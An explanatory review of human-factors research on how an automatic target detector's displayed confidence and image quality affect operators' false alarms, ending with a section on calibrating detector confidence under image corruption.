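Still, the low rating had a much weaker effect than the high one, although the two are equally informative and would move an ideal analyst's threshold equally far. Relative to images without advice, the high rating moved the students' threshold by 0.53 and the low rating moved it by 0.27. The average yes rates and false-alarm rates imply that the students were right on about 68% of the images marked 75% but only 57% of those marked 25%. Following the rating would have made them right on 75% in both cases, so they made less use of the detector's information when its confidence was low.

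This asymmetry would arise if some students treated 25% as a reason to say no and others took it as a sign that the detector was useless. Spain mentions two other possible causes. The message said that a target "could be present" even at 25%, which may have made students more likely to say yes, and people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it never displayed the same information as "75% confident that there is no target".

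### Whether the rise is a straight line

The false-alarm rate rose by 27 percentage points as the displayed confidence rose by 50 points from the lowest to the highest rating, or 0.54 percentage points for each point of confidence. All three averages lie within about one point of the fitted line.

The smaller study by Spain and Bliss gives steeper slopes, 0.74 on the clearer images and 0.80 on the noisier ones. On the clearer images, the rate rose 14 points between 25% and 50% confidence and 23 points between 50% and 75%. On the noisier ones, it rose 17 points and then 23. With 41 students, the larger second rise could easily be due to chance, and the slope of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

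Three ratings also can't show whether the relationship is linear in the percentage or in the log-odds of a target, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The ideal threshold depends directly on the log-odds, not the percentage. The ratings 25%, 50% and 75% are evenly spaced on both scales, with log-odds of −1.10, 0 and 1.10, so a relationship that is straight on one scale will also look straight on the other unless more ratings are tested.

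Closer to 0% and 100%, equal steps in percentage points no longer match roughly equal steps in log-odds. A step from 95% to 99% is small in percentage points but large in log-odds, because the odds of a target rise from 19:1 to 99:1. All the figures in the table are extrapolated from Spain's results. The first row continues the straight line in percentages. The second assumes that the students' threshold changes linearly with the log-odds and that d′ stays at 0.3.

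| Displayed confidence | 1% | 5% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, straight line in percentages | 23% | 25% | 73% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate, threshold linear in log-odds | 4% | 14% | 85% | 95% |

If the first row is right, a detector that displays 99% is hardly more persuasive than one that displays 95%, and people will still reject a quarter of its false alarms; if the second is right, they will accept nearly all of them. A rational analyst would respond to the log-odds, but Spain's display also showed the percentage as a bar of proportional length, and students who used the bar might well have responded to its length. People may also treat 99% as certainty, which neither row accounts for. An experiment with ratings such as 5%, 50% and 95% would settle much of this.

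### Fewer false alarms where the rate is highest

The students' false-alarm rate was highest when the displayed confidence was 75%, but they gave fewer false alarms there than at 25%. The next table applies Spain's averages to 100 images at each confidence rating. The counts and shares of wrong reports are calculated from those averages; Spain does not report them.

| Per 100 images at each rating | 25% | 50% | 75% |
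|---|---|---|---|
| Images without a target | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| False-alarm rate | 36% | 48% | 63% |
| False alarms | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| All "yes" reports | 36 | 54 | 75 |
| Share of "yes" reports that are wrong | 75% | 44% | 21% |

As displayed confidence rises, the number of false alarms falls by about 40%, and the share of reports that are wrong falls even more steeply. Students' reports were wrong three times out of four when the displayed confidence was 25%, and about one time in five when it was 75%. An officer deciding which reports to check first should therefore start with those made at low confidence.

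The totals matter for judging whether the displayed confidence did harm. Over these 300 images, the students would give 67 false alarms with the detector's advice and 69 at their unaided rate of about 46%. The detector therefore barely changed the total but moved false alarms from the low ratings to the high ones. The students also found more targets, about 98 of the 150, than the roughly 84 that neutral observers with the control group's sensitivity would find.

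Spain treats the rise in false alarms as a drawback of displaying confidence and compares it to automation bias. This reading has some merit. A student who reports a target because of a red bar may have stopped weighing the picture itself, and an analyst who works mostly on highly rated images will have a high false-alarm rate. The students' leniency at a 75% rating could also be a serious error in a real military setting. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the best false-alarm rate at that rating for someone with a d′ of 0.3 is 44%, well below the students' 63%. The best rate falls towards zero as false alarms become worse relative to misses.

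The other reading is that the students made sensible but incomplete use of good information. This fits the results better under the scoring they faced, because they found more targets with about the same number of false alarms and would have scored more points by following the ratings more closely. However, this reading depends on the ratings being calibrated. If the detector had displayed 75% on images of which only a quarter contained a target, the students would have been just as willing to report a target, but with none of the benefit.

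### Expert analysts and more reliable advice

Trained analysts might respond to a detector's confidence differently from students with an hour's experience. In 2007, two years before Spain's dissertation, *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, by Setter, Marciano and colleagues, reported a similar experiment with 12 expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors. The detector drew red rectangles around some objects, and the analysts clicked on every object they took to be a target.

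The analysts knew how reliable the rectangles were. In one block of 12 images, 80% of the marked objects were real targets, in another 50% and in a third 33%. Each block had a counterpart that showed mirror images of the same pictures without rectangles, so that differences in difficulty between the images would cancel out.

| Reliability of the detector | Hit rate with detector | Hit rate without | False-alarm rate with detector | False-alarm rate without |
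|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

The most reliable detector raised both hits and false alarms, the 50% detector changed neither, and the least reliable one lowered both, a pattern Spain later found in students. The effect on d′ did not differ significantly between the three reliability levels, which again suggests that reliability changed people's threshold for reporting a target rather than how well they read the images.

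The result for false alarms is less certain than the one for hits, because its p-value was right at the usual cutoff of .05. The false-alarm rate also covers all the distractors, whether or not the detector had marked them. The analysts may have accepted more of the marked distractors at 80% and become stricter about the unmarked ones, and these changes would partly cancel out in the overall rate. For that reason, the slope of about 0.3 points per point of reliability isn't directly comparable with Spain's 0.54.

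Setter and colleagues reasoned from their results that if a future detector gave each object its own confidence rating, analysts would become more lenient only where a target was likely, so hits would rise without a matching rise in false alarms. Spain's detector similarly rated each image separately, and the totals above support this prediction. The false-alarm rate rose on the highly rated images, but the fall at the low ratings offset this.

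### Why better information often brings little benefit

People who respond to displayed confidence do not always perform better. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. For about half of them, the system also showed whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%. The task was planning rather than visual search, and the equivalent of a false alarm was accepting a wrong recommendation.

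The students accepted more of the system's recommendations, both right and wrong, when it displayed high confidence, and their d′ did not change. They also decided faster and found the task less demanding. But as a group they were no more accurate than the students who never saw the confidence ratings.

Part of the explanation may be that students had little to gain from the separate ratings. Both ratings were above 50%, so a student with no opinion should accept the advice either way. The rating helps only when a student doubts the advice and must decide how seriously to take that doubt. By the threshold formula, a student with a d′ of 1 who used the 75% figure perfectly would be right about 78% of the time, and perfect use of the two separate ratings would raise this only to about 80%. An experiment could easily miss a difference that small. Spain's ratings could help more because they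 fell on both sides of 50%, and a change from 25% to 75% can reverse the best answer.

A similar problem affects Swanson's experiment, in which 115 students looked for an abnormal "cell" among five irregular shapes. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that labelled every sample normal or abnormal and was right 84% of the time. Three more groups had graded aids that labelled a sample only when the evidence was strong enough and otherwise showed a neutral message. The strictest graded aid labelled 47% of the samples and was right on 96% of those, while the most lenient labelled 82% and was right on 90%. All four aids had the same underlying sensitivity, a d′ of 2.

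The groups with an aid detected abnormalities better than the group without one, but the graded aids did not significantly outperform the simple one. Students agreed slightly more often with the correct verdicts of the more reliable aids, but the difference was not significant. This does not necessarily contradict the radar experiments, in which people followed advice more when it was more likely to be right, because Swanson's students knew only that their aid was imperfect. They saw no percentage, each worked with a single aid, and with 23 students in a group only a large difference would have shown up. Swanson also measured sensitivity and agreement but not false-alarm rates, so we cannot tell whether the more reliable aids led to more false alarms.

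The graded aids were more reliable, but they also helped with fewer samples. The strictest one gave no help on more than half of them, so a student who repeated its verdicts and guessed on the rest would be right only about 72% of the time, compared with 84% for a student who repeated the simple aid's verdicts. To do better with the strictest aid, students had to be good at the task themselves.

People do poorly at combining even very good advice with what they see. In the first experiment of *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making*, 40 people judged whether a square of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the true split was 52 to 48. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its verdict and an estimate of how strong the evidence was. Ideally, people would average the two sources, weighting each by its sensitivity (d′). If the sources' errors are independent, the combined sensitivity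 is then the square root of the sum of the two squared d′ values, which is always higher than either d′ alone.

The participants fell well short of that. Their aided sensitivity came closest to the two least efficient of the seven models, and it was about the same in a second experiment in which the aid gave only a verdict, with no estimate of its strength. One of the inefficient models assumes that people accept the aid's answer when they agree with it and choose at random when they don't. With a 93% reliable aid, a person who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 87% of the time using this method, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the aid. Results were similar in face matching, where participants in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* did not on average beat the 95% accuracy of the system advising them.

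In the radar experiment, the students achieved roughly a third of the accuracy gain possible from using the detector's ratings. On the images that came with a rating, an analyst with a d′ of 0.3 would be right about 56% of the time if they ignored the ratings and about 69% of the time if they used them perfectly. The students were right on about 60% of these images.

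## How poor images raise false alarms, and whether confidence multiplies the effect

An ideal analyst gives a detector's confidence rating more weight when the image is less informative. If people do the same, a high rating should cause more extra false alarms on a noisy image than on a clear one, so noise and displayed confidence would strengthen each other's effects. But poor images also cause false alarms in people working without an aid, so any test of the combined effect has to subtract those.

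### What degradation does to an unaided viewer

Noise, blur and clutter all lower image quality, but they raise false alarms in different ways. Noise makes the observer's impressions more variable, so false alarms rise even if the threshold stays the same.

Blur and low resolution remove detail from the target. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold, and blur weakens the impression targets make until d′ is 1. If the threshold does not move, the hit rate drops from 84% to 50%, but the false-alarm rate stays at 16%. The false-alarm rate rises only if the observer starts to accept weaker impressions. Moving the threshold back to the midpoint between the target and non-target curves would raise the hit rate to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 31%.

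Blur can also raise false alarms directly by hiding the details that distinguish a harmless object from a target, such as the direction a tank faced in Spain's radar task.

Clutter adds objects that could be mistaken for a target. If each target-like object has a 2% chance of fooling the viewer, independently of the others, an image with no target produces a false alarm 10% of the time when it contains five such objects and 33% of the time when it contains twenty. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, by See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998), describes a 1987 experiment by Pashler in which people looked for the letter C in a ring of six letters. They were slower and made more misses and false alarms when more of the other letters were Gs instead of Xs and Ls. Pashler proposed that people first take in the whole display and pick out whatever resembles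 the target, then check those items one at a time. On this account, each extra lookalike adds another check that the viewer could get wrong.

### Clutter and expectation in night-vision tests

The largest effects of clutter come from US Army tests that Silk (1995) analysed in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*. Twenty-two military observers searched for vehicles in 60 photographs of a model landscape, processed to look like the view through a thermal sight. They clicked on everything that might be a target, then rated their own confidence in each mark as 0, 25, 50 or 100%. Most images contained three to seven vehicles, so Silk counted false alarms per image. That figure can exceed one and is not comparable with a false-alarm rate.

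Silk scored clutter by how much brightness varied within small patches of the picture. False alarms rose roughly with the cube of this score, so doubling the clutter multiplied them by about eight. With the lower-resolution sensor, the fitted curve gives about half a false alarm per image at a score of 4 and more than four at a score of 8. Clutter also increased confident mistakes. Doubling it multiplied the false alarms that observers were 100% sure of by between 10 and 13. The curves are based on only eight backgrounds, which may have differed in ways other than clutter.

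At the same clutter score, observers gave about three and a half times as many false alarms with the lower-resolution sensor as with the sharper one, and five or six times as many false alarms they were sure of. These ratios probably overstate the effect of resolution on any one scene, because lower resolution smooths the picture and so lowers its clutter score.

The clutter score was much worse at predicting where in a picture the false alarms would fall. Fewer than 60% of the places with several false alarms were near one of the 20 busiest spots in the image. Silk attributes this to observers recognising many busy spots as objects such as bushes or rocks and ruling them out. If so, clutter should cause the most false alarms when the picture is too poor for observers to recognise these objects.

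Silk concluded that observers' expectations mattered more than clutter. In a second series of tests, about 85% of the images contained exactly one target, and observers gave about a twentieth as many false alarms per image as in the first. The second series also used real thermal pictures, unlike the first, so expectation may not explain the whole difference.

A comparison within the second series is more convincing. It used ten backgrounds, each in seven versions that differed only in the vehicle, which in six versions had been altered to look less like a vehicle. Observers missed the altered vehicles more often and also gave more false alarms on those images. Silk infers that observers had learned to expect one target per image and responded differently to the same background when they had not found the target.

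Poor image quality can raise false alarms by hiding the real target. These errors occurred on images that contained a vehicle, so they would not count towards a false-alarm rate. But an analyst who expects a target in an empty image has the same reason to settle for a lookalike.

The observers also varied about three times as much in their thresholds as in their sensitivity. Some were as cautious when a mark showed 0% confidence as others were when it showed 100%. An experiment on image quality should therefore show the same people both good and bad images, as Spain's did. If it used separate groups, a difference between them could reflect one group's greater readiness to say yes.

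### A radar study in which quality hardly mattered

See and colleagues found that image quality had almost no effect. Ten operators, nearly all of them military airmen, looked for a mobile missile launcher in simulated radar images that could also contain cargo trucks. The images had a resolution of two or four feet and showed 15, 45 or 135 trees. Each operator judged 1,560 images, with no time limit.

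The false-alarm rate was 3% in low and medium clutter and 4% in high clutter. A false alarm could be a yes to an image with only a truck or a yes to the wrong object in an image with a launcher. Nobody gave a false alarm on a scene without vehicles. Sensitivity fell from a d′ of 3.5 in low clutter to 3.4 in high clutter. Resolution had no overall effect on the false-alarm rate or sensitivity, but operators decided more slowly and felt less confident with the coarser images.

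This is weak evidence that image quality is harmless. When a neutral observer's d′ falls from 3.5 to 3.4, the false-alarm rate should rise by only about half a percentage point, so there was almost no effect to detect. Practice also made an already easy task easier. In a preliminary count, the false-alarm rate fell from 3% in the first of five blocks to 0.4% in the last.

Another problem with comparing the resolutions is that the coarser images seemed to cover a larger area with the same number of trees, so they looked less crowded. See and colleagues suggest this is why operators found slightly more launchers at the coarser resolution in high clutter, the opposite of what happened in low and medium clutter.

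Spain gave students one second per image and used random pixel noise, as MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty had in their 1994 research on target detection. Averaged over the three confidence ratings, d′ fell from about 0.63 on the clearer images to about zero on the noisier ones, where the students could evidently make out almost nothing. Their threshold also fell, from −0.01 to −0.18.

The loss of sensitivity and the lower threshold both raise false alarms. Starting from the averages for the clearer images, the loss of sensitivity alone would add about 12 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, and the lower threshold would add about 7 more. The actual rise was 13 points, so these figures only roughly indicate how much each contributed. Target-like speckle may also account for some of the shift in threshold.

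### Why people might depend more on an aid when they see poorly

A viewer with a poor picture has little evidence to weigh against the detector's and has trouble noticing when the detector is wrong. Suppose a detector reports a target and the viewer has a d′ of 2. The viewer's own impression will contradict the report on 84% of the images without a target but on only 16% of those with one, so disagreement is a good sign of a detector error. At a d′ of 0.3 the figures are 56% and 44%, and disagreement is only very weak evidence of an error. A person who sees this badly could work with a poor detector for a long time without realizing it is poor, unless someone supplies the right answers.

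Spain cites two studies by Wickens and colleagues, from 1999 and 2000, in which people depended more on an automated cue when the task was difficult. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people lose more trust in a detector when it makes an error on a task they find easy than on one they find hard. The first result is about dependence and the second is about trust, and neither establishes that false alarms rise.

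Maltz and Shinar (2003) varied image quality in a target-detection task with an imperfect cueing system. Cues improved performance on the difficult images and impaired it on the easy ones. Maltz and Shinar thought the cues had added to the workload. Spain suggests instead that the system's errors were obvious on the easy images, so people came to distrust it and stopped using it. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because people who ignore a cue should perform as well as they would without one, not worse. The cues must also have interfered with the task, by adding to the workload, distracting people or leading them to follow false cues. Maltz and Shinar did not measure trust, so their results cannot show whether distrust contributed.

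False cues were harmful in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997). Twelve observers looked for a missile launcher in real radar images from test flights in Florida. They saw 180 images twice, once without help and once with four boxes marking possible targets. Each image contained three vehicles, the launcher and two others, so at least one box would normally be on something other than a vehicle.

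Overall, the boxes made observers more confident but no more accurate and no faster. When all four of the cueing system's boxes were false alarms, observers did worse than with no boxes. They did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles. Background foliage made them slower, less accurate and less confident, and See and colleagues suggest that reliable cues may help most in such scenes. Every image contained a launcher, so the study measured whether people found it but could not measure how often they would report one in an image without one.

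The same report describes two older experiments on false cues. In one, by Jauer and colleagues in 1986, people designated the right target 67% of the time without cues. Cues raised this to 93% when none were false and to 90% when each image had one false cue. With three false cues per image, accuracy was 67%, the same as without cues.

In the other experiment, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) asked observers to look at images marked by 16 versions of a detector and rate each version's tactical value. After the ratings, observers could compare each version's marks with the real target locations to see how often it erred. Only two versions scored above 50 out of 100, and both found at least 70% of targets with at most one false alarm per image. The experiment measured observers' opinions of the detector, not how well they performed with it. On a battlefield, users with poor images would have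 little to check a detector's marks against.

Spain's results offer a partial test of the idea that obvious errors reduce dependence. On the clearer images, but not the noisier ones, the change in trust and yes answers over the three sessions varied with the rating. Trust in the 75% messages held at about 3.2 out of 5 for two sessions and then fell to 3.02. The share of yes answers changed like this:

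| Clearer images | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% confidence | 74% | 75% | 63% |
| 50% confidence | 55% | 50% | 44% |
| 25% confidence | 36% | 28% | not reported |

Spain attributes the decline to the detector's errors, which students could see for themselves on the clearer images. But the program told students after every answer whether they were right, which exposed those errors just as well on the noisier images. Students who stopped using the detector would also say yes about half the time whatever the rating, so their yes answers should have risen when the rating was 25%. They fell, which brought the students closer to the detector's advice. A growing reluctance to say yes, with no change in dependence on the detector, would explain the table better.

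### Whether noise and confidence add or multiply

For an ideal analyst, raising the displayed confidence from 25% to 75% adds 27 percentage points to the false-alarm rate at a d′ of 2 and 67 points at a d′ of 1.

Spain found no sign of such a difference in the students' false-alarm rates. Noise and displayed confidence each had a large effect, but their interaction was not significant. An interaction would mean that the effect of displayed confidence depends on image quality. If the two effects add instead, the averages imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 30% on clearer images marked 25% confidence and 70% on noisier images marked 75% confidence.

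The smaller study by Spain and Bliss reports the false alarm rate for every combination of image quality and confidence, so we can check directly whether the two effects add or multiply. Clearer images marked 25% had a rate of 26%. The rate rose to 41% when the images were noisier and to 63% when the clearer images were marked 75%. Noisier images marked 75% should therefore have a rate of 78% if the effects add, or 99% if they multiply. The actual rate was 81%.

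That seems to settle the question in favour of adding, but whether effects add or multiply depends on the scale. The last four rows of this table are calculated from the first two:

| | 25% confidence | 50% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, clearer images | 26% | 40% | 63% |
| False-alarm rate, noisier images | 41% | 58% | 81% |
| Increase in percentage points | 15 | 18 | 18 |
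| False-alarm rate, noisier ÷ clearer | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| Correct-rejection rate, clearer ÷ noisier | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of a false alarm, noisier ÷ clearer | 1.98 | 2.07 | 2.50 |

Noise raises the false-alarm rate by about the same number of percentage points at every confidence rating. As a ratio of false-alarm rates, its effect shrinks as confidence rises, but as a ratio of correct-rejection rates (100% minus the false-alarm rate), it grows. All three descriptions are correct for the same six numbers. They differ partly because rates cannot exceed 100%, so a rate that starts at 63% cannot double.

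The right scale depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many false alarms a unit will have to handle needs percentage points. The theory is about thresholds, so a test of it should compare thresholds, or at least false-alarm rates converted to z scores. In z scores, the effect of noise in the smaller study was 0.42 at 25% confidence, 0.46 at 50% and 0.55 at 75%. This slight increase could easily be chance in a sample of 41.

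The dissertation could also have missed a fairly large interaction. Each student saw so few target-absent images at each rating and noise level that, even with 80 students, the interaction estimate has a standard error of at least 3.6 percentage points from chance variation alone. If changing the rating from 25% to 75% really added 23 points to the false-alarm rate on the clearer images and 30 on the noisier ones, the experiment would have had at most an even chance of detecting the difference.

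The study also tested the theory under conditions where it predicts little difference between clearer and poorer images. The students could see so little in either kind of image that an ideal analyst would have followed the rating almost completely on both. With a d′ of 0.63, as on the clearer images, an ideal analyst's false-alarm rate would rise from 2% at the lowest rating to 92% at the highest. With a d′ of zero, it would rise from 0% to 100%.

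### The interaction for the "expert" aid

An interaction did appear in two other measures, but only among students who believed that their aid was an "expert" system:

| "Expert" aid | 25% confidence | 50% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers, clearer images | 37% | 51% | 73% |
| Yes answers, noisier images | 41% | 64% | 82% |
| Threshold, clearer images | 0.24 | −0.02 | −0.49 |
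| Threshold, noisier images | 0.21 | −0.35 | −0.75 |

At 75% confidence, noise lowered the threshold from −0.49 to −0.75. At 25%, noise did not significantly change the threshold or the share of yes answers. Spain concludes that an aid's perceived capability matters most when the task is difficult, and refers to Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion. In that theory, people who feel unable to judge the content of a message rely instead on surface cues, such as the reputation of its source.

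The table supports the part about reputation better than the idea that noise makes people follow the confidence rating. Noise had its largest effect at 50%, where the rating carries no information about whether a target is present. The gap in yes answers between the 25% and 75% ratings best measures how closely students followed the rating, and noise widened it only from 36 to 41 points. The gap in thresholds widened from 0.73 to 0.96. Students who could see almost nothing followed the rating only a little more than students who could see something. On a noisy image, they may have taken the words "a target could be present", from a detector they respected, as a mild yes unless the rating was low.

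Spain calculated both measures from the same yes and no answers, so neither independently confirms the other. The p-values for the full interactions, .026 for yes answers and .036 for the threshold, are also only modest evidence in a dissertation with so many tests. Spain had predicted an interaction for yes answers, which counts in its favour, but had expected it mainly at high confidence. Yes answers have an advantage over false-alarm rates because they use all 24 images at each rating and noise level. But they include hits, so a significant result for yes answers does not establish the same result for false alarms. Spain writes in the discussion that students were more likely to give false alarms when the expert aid was highly or moderately confident, but the analysis of false-alarm rates found no significant interaction to support this.

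### False alarms that would have happened anyway

Students gave false alarms on 81% of the noisier images marked 75% confidence and on 57% of those shown without advice, so automation bias caused by the rating can account for only 24 points of the 81% rate. On the clearer images, the rate was 63% at 75% confidence and 36% without advice, a difference of 27 points. The high rating therefore added slightly less on poor images than on good ones, while the low rating had a larger effect on poor images.

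The dissertation's control group provides a cleaner baseline. Spain does not give the group's false-alarm rates by noise level, but reports averages for all 106 students of 40% on clearer images and 54% on noisier ones. Together with the aided students' rates, these averages imply that the control group gave false alarms on between 34% and 38% of the clearer images and between 51% and 53% of the noisier ones. Noise thus raised the control group's rate by about 15 points, at least as much as the 13 points among the aided students.

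Poor images cause some false alarms on their own, and removing the detector would not prevent these. A high total of false alarms on poor images is therefore not enough to blame the combination of a poor image and a confident detector. An investigator would have to show that the confidence rating adds more false alarms on poor images than on good ones.

### Sensitivity and trust on the noisier images

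Spain found that image quality and confidence interacted significantly in their effect on sensitivity (d′). On the clearer images, d′ fell from 0.79 at 25% confidence to 0.45 at 75%. On the noisier images, it rose slightly, from −0.10 to 0.06. Spain takes this to mean that the ratings helped students when the task was hard and hurt them when it was easy, and compares the finding to Maltz and Shinar's results.

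A rating can't help anyone tell apart images that all carry it, so that interpretation doesn't work. But a student who sometimes follows a 75% rating without considering the picture will say yes to some images they would otherwise have judged empty, which lowers d′. If a student with a d′ of 0.7 and a neutral threshold did this on a third of the images, the measured d′ would be about 0.5, close to the observed 0.45. Following the 25% rating on a fifth of the images would also lower d′, to about 0.6, so this can't explain why d′ was as high as 0.79 at that rating. Only six images with that rating contained targets, so a few that were easy to spot could have raised it.

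The rise on the noisier images may not be real. It is 0.16, less than twice its standard error if the two averages vary independently. The half-count correction, if Spain used it, could also have inflated the figure at 75%. If one student in nine said yes to every image with that rating, the correction alone could produce an average of 0.06.

Students said yes more often on the noisier images but trusted the detector's diagnosis slightly less. They may have assumed that noise impaired the detector as much as it impaired them. That would be sensible for a real detector, but Spain had made the simulated one equally accurate at both noise levels. Or a glimpse of heavy speckle may have made them less sure of everything, so they rated both the diagnosis and their own answer lower.

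The lower ratings probably do not reflect a considered judgment of the detector. After each noise level, the students also completed a longer questionnaire about their trust in the detector and estimated its reliability. Neither measure differed significantly between clearer and noisier images.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would use images chosen by how well people can read them rather than by how much noise they contain. Unaided viewers might have a d′ of about 2 on the good images and about 1 on the poor ones. At those values, the theory predicts a large difference in how much displayed confidence affects false alarms. Even people who moved their thresholds only a fifth of the ideal distance would show an interaction, with their false-alarm rate rising between the 25% and 75% ratings by about 5 percentage points on the good images and 15 on the poor ones.

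Reliably detecting a difference of 10 points takes more target-absent images than Spain used. With 40 at each rating and noise level, 80 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, if chance in the individual answers were the only source of error. But keeping the 75% rating calibrated would mean showing 160 images to get 40 without a target. With the other ratings and the images without advice, each participant would judge nearly 750 images, which would take about four hours at the pace of Spain's students.

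The experimenter should rotate the images between ratings, so that the same empty picture is rated 25% for some participants and 75% for others while each participant still sees calibrated ratings. A control group should judge all the pictures without an aid. The instructions should state that the detector is equally accurate on good and poor images, because otherwise some participants will discount its advice on the poor ones. Half of the participants could work without feedback, which would show whether people depend more on a detector when they can't see its errors. The experimenter should decide in advance whether to test for an interaction in thresholds or in percentage points, since the same answers could show an interaction on one scale and none on the other.

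## When the detector's confidence is wrong on poor images

The ratings in Spain's radar experiment stayed calibrated on noisy images because they did not depend on the images. A real detector has to compute its confidence from the same degraded image that the operator sees, so when it reports 75% confidence, it may no longer be right three times in four.

### From image features to an alarm

A detector first reduces the image to measurements, called features. McGowan (2010) used features that describe size, contrast and texture to study how lower resolution affects target recognition in radar images. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a raw score. A neural network learns its own features but also produces raw scores, called logits, one for each possible label.

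The network then converts the logits ℓ into percentages with the softmax formula:

p_k = e^(ℓ_k) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j)

If the only labels are "target" and "no target", the percentage depends on the difference between the two logits. A difference of 1.1 gives 75% and a difference of 2.9 gives 95%. The formula does not guarantee that 75% of the images scored at 75% contain a target, because the actual share depends on the images.

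The last step is often a cutoff. For example, a detector that draws boxes around objects may hide every box with a score below 0.7, so the operator never sees the lower-scoring candidates.

Poor image quality changes the features the detector measures, and these changes affect the confidence it displays. Halving the resolution shortens a tank from 40 pixels to 20. Compression discards fine texture and can add edges that were not in the scene. Noise makes every measurement vary more. The formula converts the resulting score to a confidence value exactly as it would for a clear image.

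Suppose a detector has a d′ of 2 and correct percentages on clear images, half of which contain a target. Noise might then double the spread of its scores, or blur might weaken the scores of the targets alone. Either change can reduce d′ to 1, but with different results if the detector keeps converting scores in the old way. These figures are calculated from normal curves:

| | Clear | Noisy | Blurred |
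|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a target among images marked 95% | 95% | 68% | 88% |
| Share with a target among images marked 75% | 75% | 57% | 74% |
| Share with a target among images marked 25% | 25% | 43% | 49% |
| Targets that score 75% or more | 67% | 59% | 29% |
| Empty images that score 75% or more | 6% | 22% | 6% |

Noise makes this detector's confidence ratings too extreme at both ends of the scale and more than triples its false alarms at a 75% cutoff. Blur doesn't change the false-alarm rate, but it drops more than half of the targets that had passed the cutoff below it. On blurred images, the 75% rating is still almost correct, but the 25% rating is badly wrong. Real degradation can combine the effects of noise and blur.

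### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of how far confidence departs from frequency is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst sorts the images into M bins by displayed confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of images in bin m, n is the total, conf_m is the average confidence and acc_m is the share correct. For a display like Spain's, acc_m is the share of images that contain a target. This made-up example has 300 poor images:

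| Displayed confidence | Images | Images with a target | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 40 | 35 points | 11.7 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 10 points | 3.3 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 | 0 points | 0 |

The ECE is 15 percentage points, or 0.15. Because it is an average, it doesn't show that the error is 35 points at the rating most likely to prompt a yes. It also doesn't show the direction of each gap, so a detector whose confidence is too low could have the same ECE.

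A classifier's confidence is usually the probability it assigns to the label it chose. Labeling an image empty with 95% confidence when it contains a target therefore raises the ECE, just as a confident false alarm does.

Object detectors rate boxes rather than whole images. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, a 2025 paper, points out that these detectors give no probability that a region is empty, so they have no equivalent of Spain's 25% rating. An analyst who checks only the displayed boxes will not count a target that has no box.

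### Recalibration on held-out images

Developers can correct a detector's percentages with labelled images kept out of training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the simplest method, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. This method divides every logit by a single number T, chosen to make the resulting probabilities fit the held-out labels as well as possible. With two labels, a T of 2 turns 95% into 81% and 75% into 63%. The labels stay in the same order of probability, so the classifier's choices and accuracy do not change.

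Two other methods are more flexible. Platt scaling can shift the scores as well as stretch or shrink them, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function that maps scores to observed frequencies.

All three learn how scores related to frequencies on the held-out images. In the example above, the right T is 1 for the clear images and 4 for the noisy ones. No single temperature would correct the blurred images, because their scores need a shift as well. If a developer recalibrates on clear images, the correction will be wrong for both the noisy and the blurred images, and the operator's display won't show the problem.

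Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found in a large benchmark that recalibration after training does not fully correct a model's confidence when the data change. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) showed that it can leave a classifier worse calibrated on new data than no recalibration. One early remedy, from *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), is to add artificial corruption of increasing intensity to the held-out images before recalibrating. This reduced calibration error on several kinds of changed data, but a developer still needs held-out images that resemble the poor ones closely enough.

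A correction to a detector's confidence scores can fail even when the images stay the same. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* used the scores of two object detectors to judge whether regions of an image were occupied or empty. For regions of one size, Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.99 to 0.002. With the same correction on regions of other sizes, the error returned to about its original level.

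### Classifiers on corrupted images

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, measured how well such corrections hold up. They fitted each one on clean images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and applied it unchanged to corrupted copies. The 15 kinds of corruption included noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts. For one classifier, ViT-B/16, the ECE was:

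| | Clean | Mildest corruption | Middle severity | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 10.8% | 15.7% | 22.6% | 33.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4% | 13.9% | 19.9% | 29.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.7% | 13.8% | 15.6% | 20.6% |
| Quantile-adaptive scaling | 2.3% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 9.9% |

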